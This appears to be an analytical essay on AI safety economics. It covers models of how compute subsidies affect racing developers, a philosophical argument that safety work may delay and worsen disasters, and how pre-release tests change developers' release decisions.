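Some outside help arrives as cheap computing power, and a developer can use that for safety or for speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when it makes a race between developers safer. Each developer in their model buys compute, X, and splits it into a part for performance, X_p, and a part for safety, X_s. Better performance relative to its rivals gives it a better chance of winning. A developer's performance p and safety s are

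p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 2, a 1% improvement in performance cuts the odds of safety by about 2%.

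Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a developer responds to a price cut by doubling both kinds of spending. The odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, so a developer that was 80% safe becomes 74% safe. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so the same developer goes from 80% to 83% safe.

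Self-driving cars may have a low θ, because customers won't buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. A system that gets better at hacking as it improves is more likely to have a high θ. Nobody knows θ for frontier AI in general.

A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, because the recipient races harder. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can put its cheap compute into safety. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better system is worth more even without rivals, the recipient has a reason to keep improving performance, and the result no longer strictly holds.

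Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always best. If it worries much more than its rival about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping it usually does more good than helping the rival. If it worries only somewhat more, helping the rival can be better. If it is more careful because it would suffer more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful developer is often better. With a comfortable lead, the less careful developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival won't cut many corners to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer would push the less careful one to take more risks.

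Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers. They didn't prove them, so combinations they didn't try may be exceptions. The model isn't about published safety research, which would raise A without making performance cheaper. It applies better to a government or cloud company that offers a developer discounted chips "for safety", because the developer can use those chips, or the ones they free up, for performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give the discount only if the developer promises a certain level of safety.

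### Does safety work only postpone a worse disaster?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a stronger claim in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They argue that safety work may make an AI disaster worse by delaying it until systems are more powerful. They compare this to giving chalk to a climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. The chalk would improve her grip, but she would then fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse.

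The argument has four premises. First, AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, safety work raises the power we should expect AI to have at that point. Fourth, we shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse. It follows that we shouldn't do AI safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false.

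This argument doesn't depend on developers becoming bolder. AI keeps growing more powerful anyway, and safety work delays the first failure until it can do more damage. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

The argument can hold even if there is a fair chance that safety work would prevent the failure altogether, the possibility that makes the first premise look like the easiest to reject. For example, if a failure without safety work would come early and kill 20,000 people, and a failure with it would come later and kill 500,000, safety work would need a better than 96% chance of preventing the failure for good to reduce expected deaths. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work can be that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and institutions, and because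 near-perfect safety takes precise control while damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, a brief lapse does more harm as AI becomes more powerful.

The second premise is weaker because it makes the first failure the measure of the whole future. That makes sense for a climber whose first fall ends the climb, but an AI industry can fail early, recover and continue. If it fails again later, the early failure's victims add to the total. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but you should obviously still save it.

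They reply that AI is less clear-cut, because the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI which seems safe could attract more investment and so bring the final disaster forward, which would be risk compensation by a whole industry. Both replies depend on how people respond to failures and to safety. The argument therefore holds only if an early disaster would stop or greatly change AI development. The case for letting visible failures happen depends on much the same assumption. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it released its most capable model yet. The break-in killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how the world would respond to 10,000 deaths, but it doesn't suggest that an early failure would stop AI development.

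Cappelen and colleagues also allow that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could grab them if she fell. Software that can shut down a misbehaving AI agent within minutes might also do both.

### Work that reveals danger

These arguments all concern work that makes a system safer at a given level of capability. Tests and risk assessments instead show people how dangerous a system already is, and the results can be reassuring or worrying.

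Suppose releasing a new model is worth 100 to a developer if the model is safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe, while withholding it is worth 60. The developer should release the model if it thinks the model has more than a 60% chance of being safe. An outside tester offers a test that passes every safe model and catches four out of five dangerous ones.

| Developer's belief that the model is sound | Decision without the test | Chance of catastrophe | Decision with the test | Chance of catastrophe |
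|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Release | 30% | Release only if it passes | 6% |
| 50% | Keep back | 0% | Release only if it passes | 10% |

The test can only make the first developer more cautious, since it already planned to release the model. The second planned to wait, so the test changes its decision only if a good result makes it bold enough to release.

An honest test can't make developers more confident on average. The second developer starts out 50% confident that its model is sound. The model has a 60% chance of passing, which would raise that confidence to 83%, and a 40% chance of failing, which would lower it to zero, so the average is still 50%. The other kind of safety work doesn't average out this way, because every success makes the developer's next step less risky.

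In September 2026 OpenAI was in the first developer's position. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but changed its mind after its own tests went badly. Bad results from outsiders could have had the same effect if OpenAI had believed them. Outside tests are therefore most useful on models from developers that are eager to release. As developers become more cautious, a larger share of tests will be of the second kind, where a pass leads to the release of a model that would otherwise have been withheld.

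A developer can also make itself overconfident by choosing which results to believe. If it commissions three independent tests like the one above and releases the model if it passes any of them, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting through, compared with 20% with one test. Deciding in advance which tests count and what happens if the model fails would help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for a related requirement, that developers document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

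Research that reveals a danger also slows only the developers that take it seriously. If researchers show that a popular training method is dangerous, a cautious company may stop using it while a reckless one carries on and takes the lead. A less careful company might then have the most advanced model, even though the research made no company bolder.
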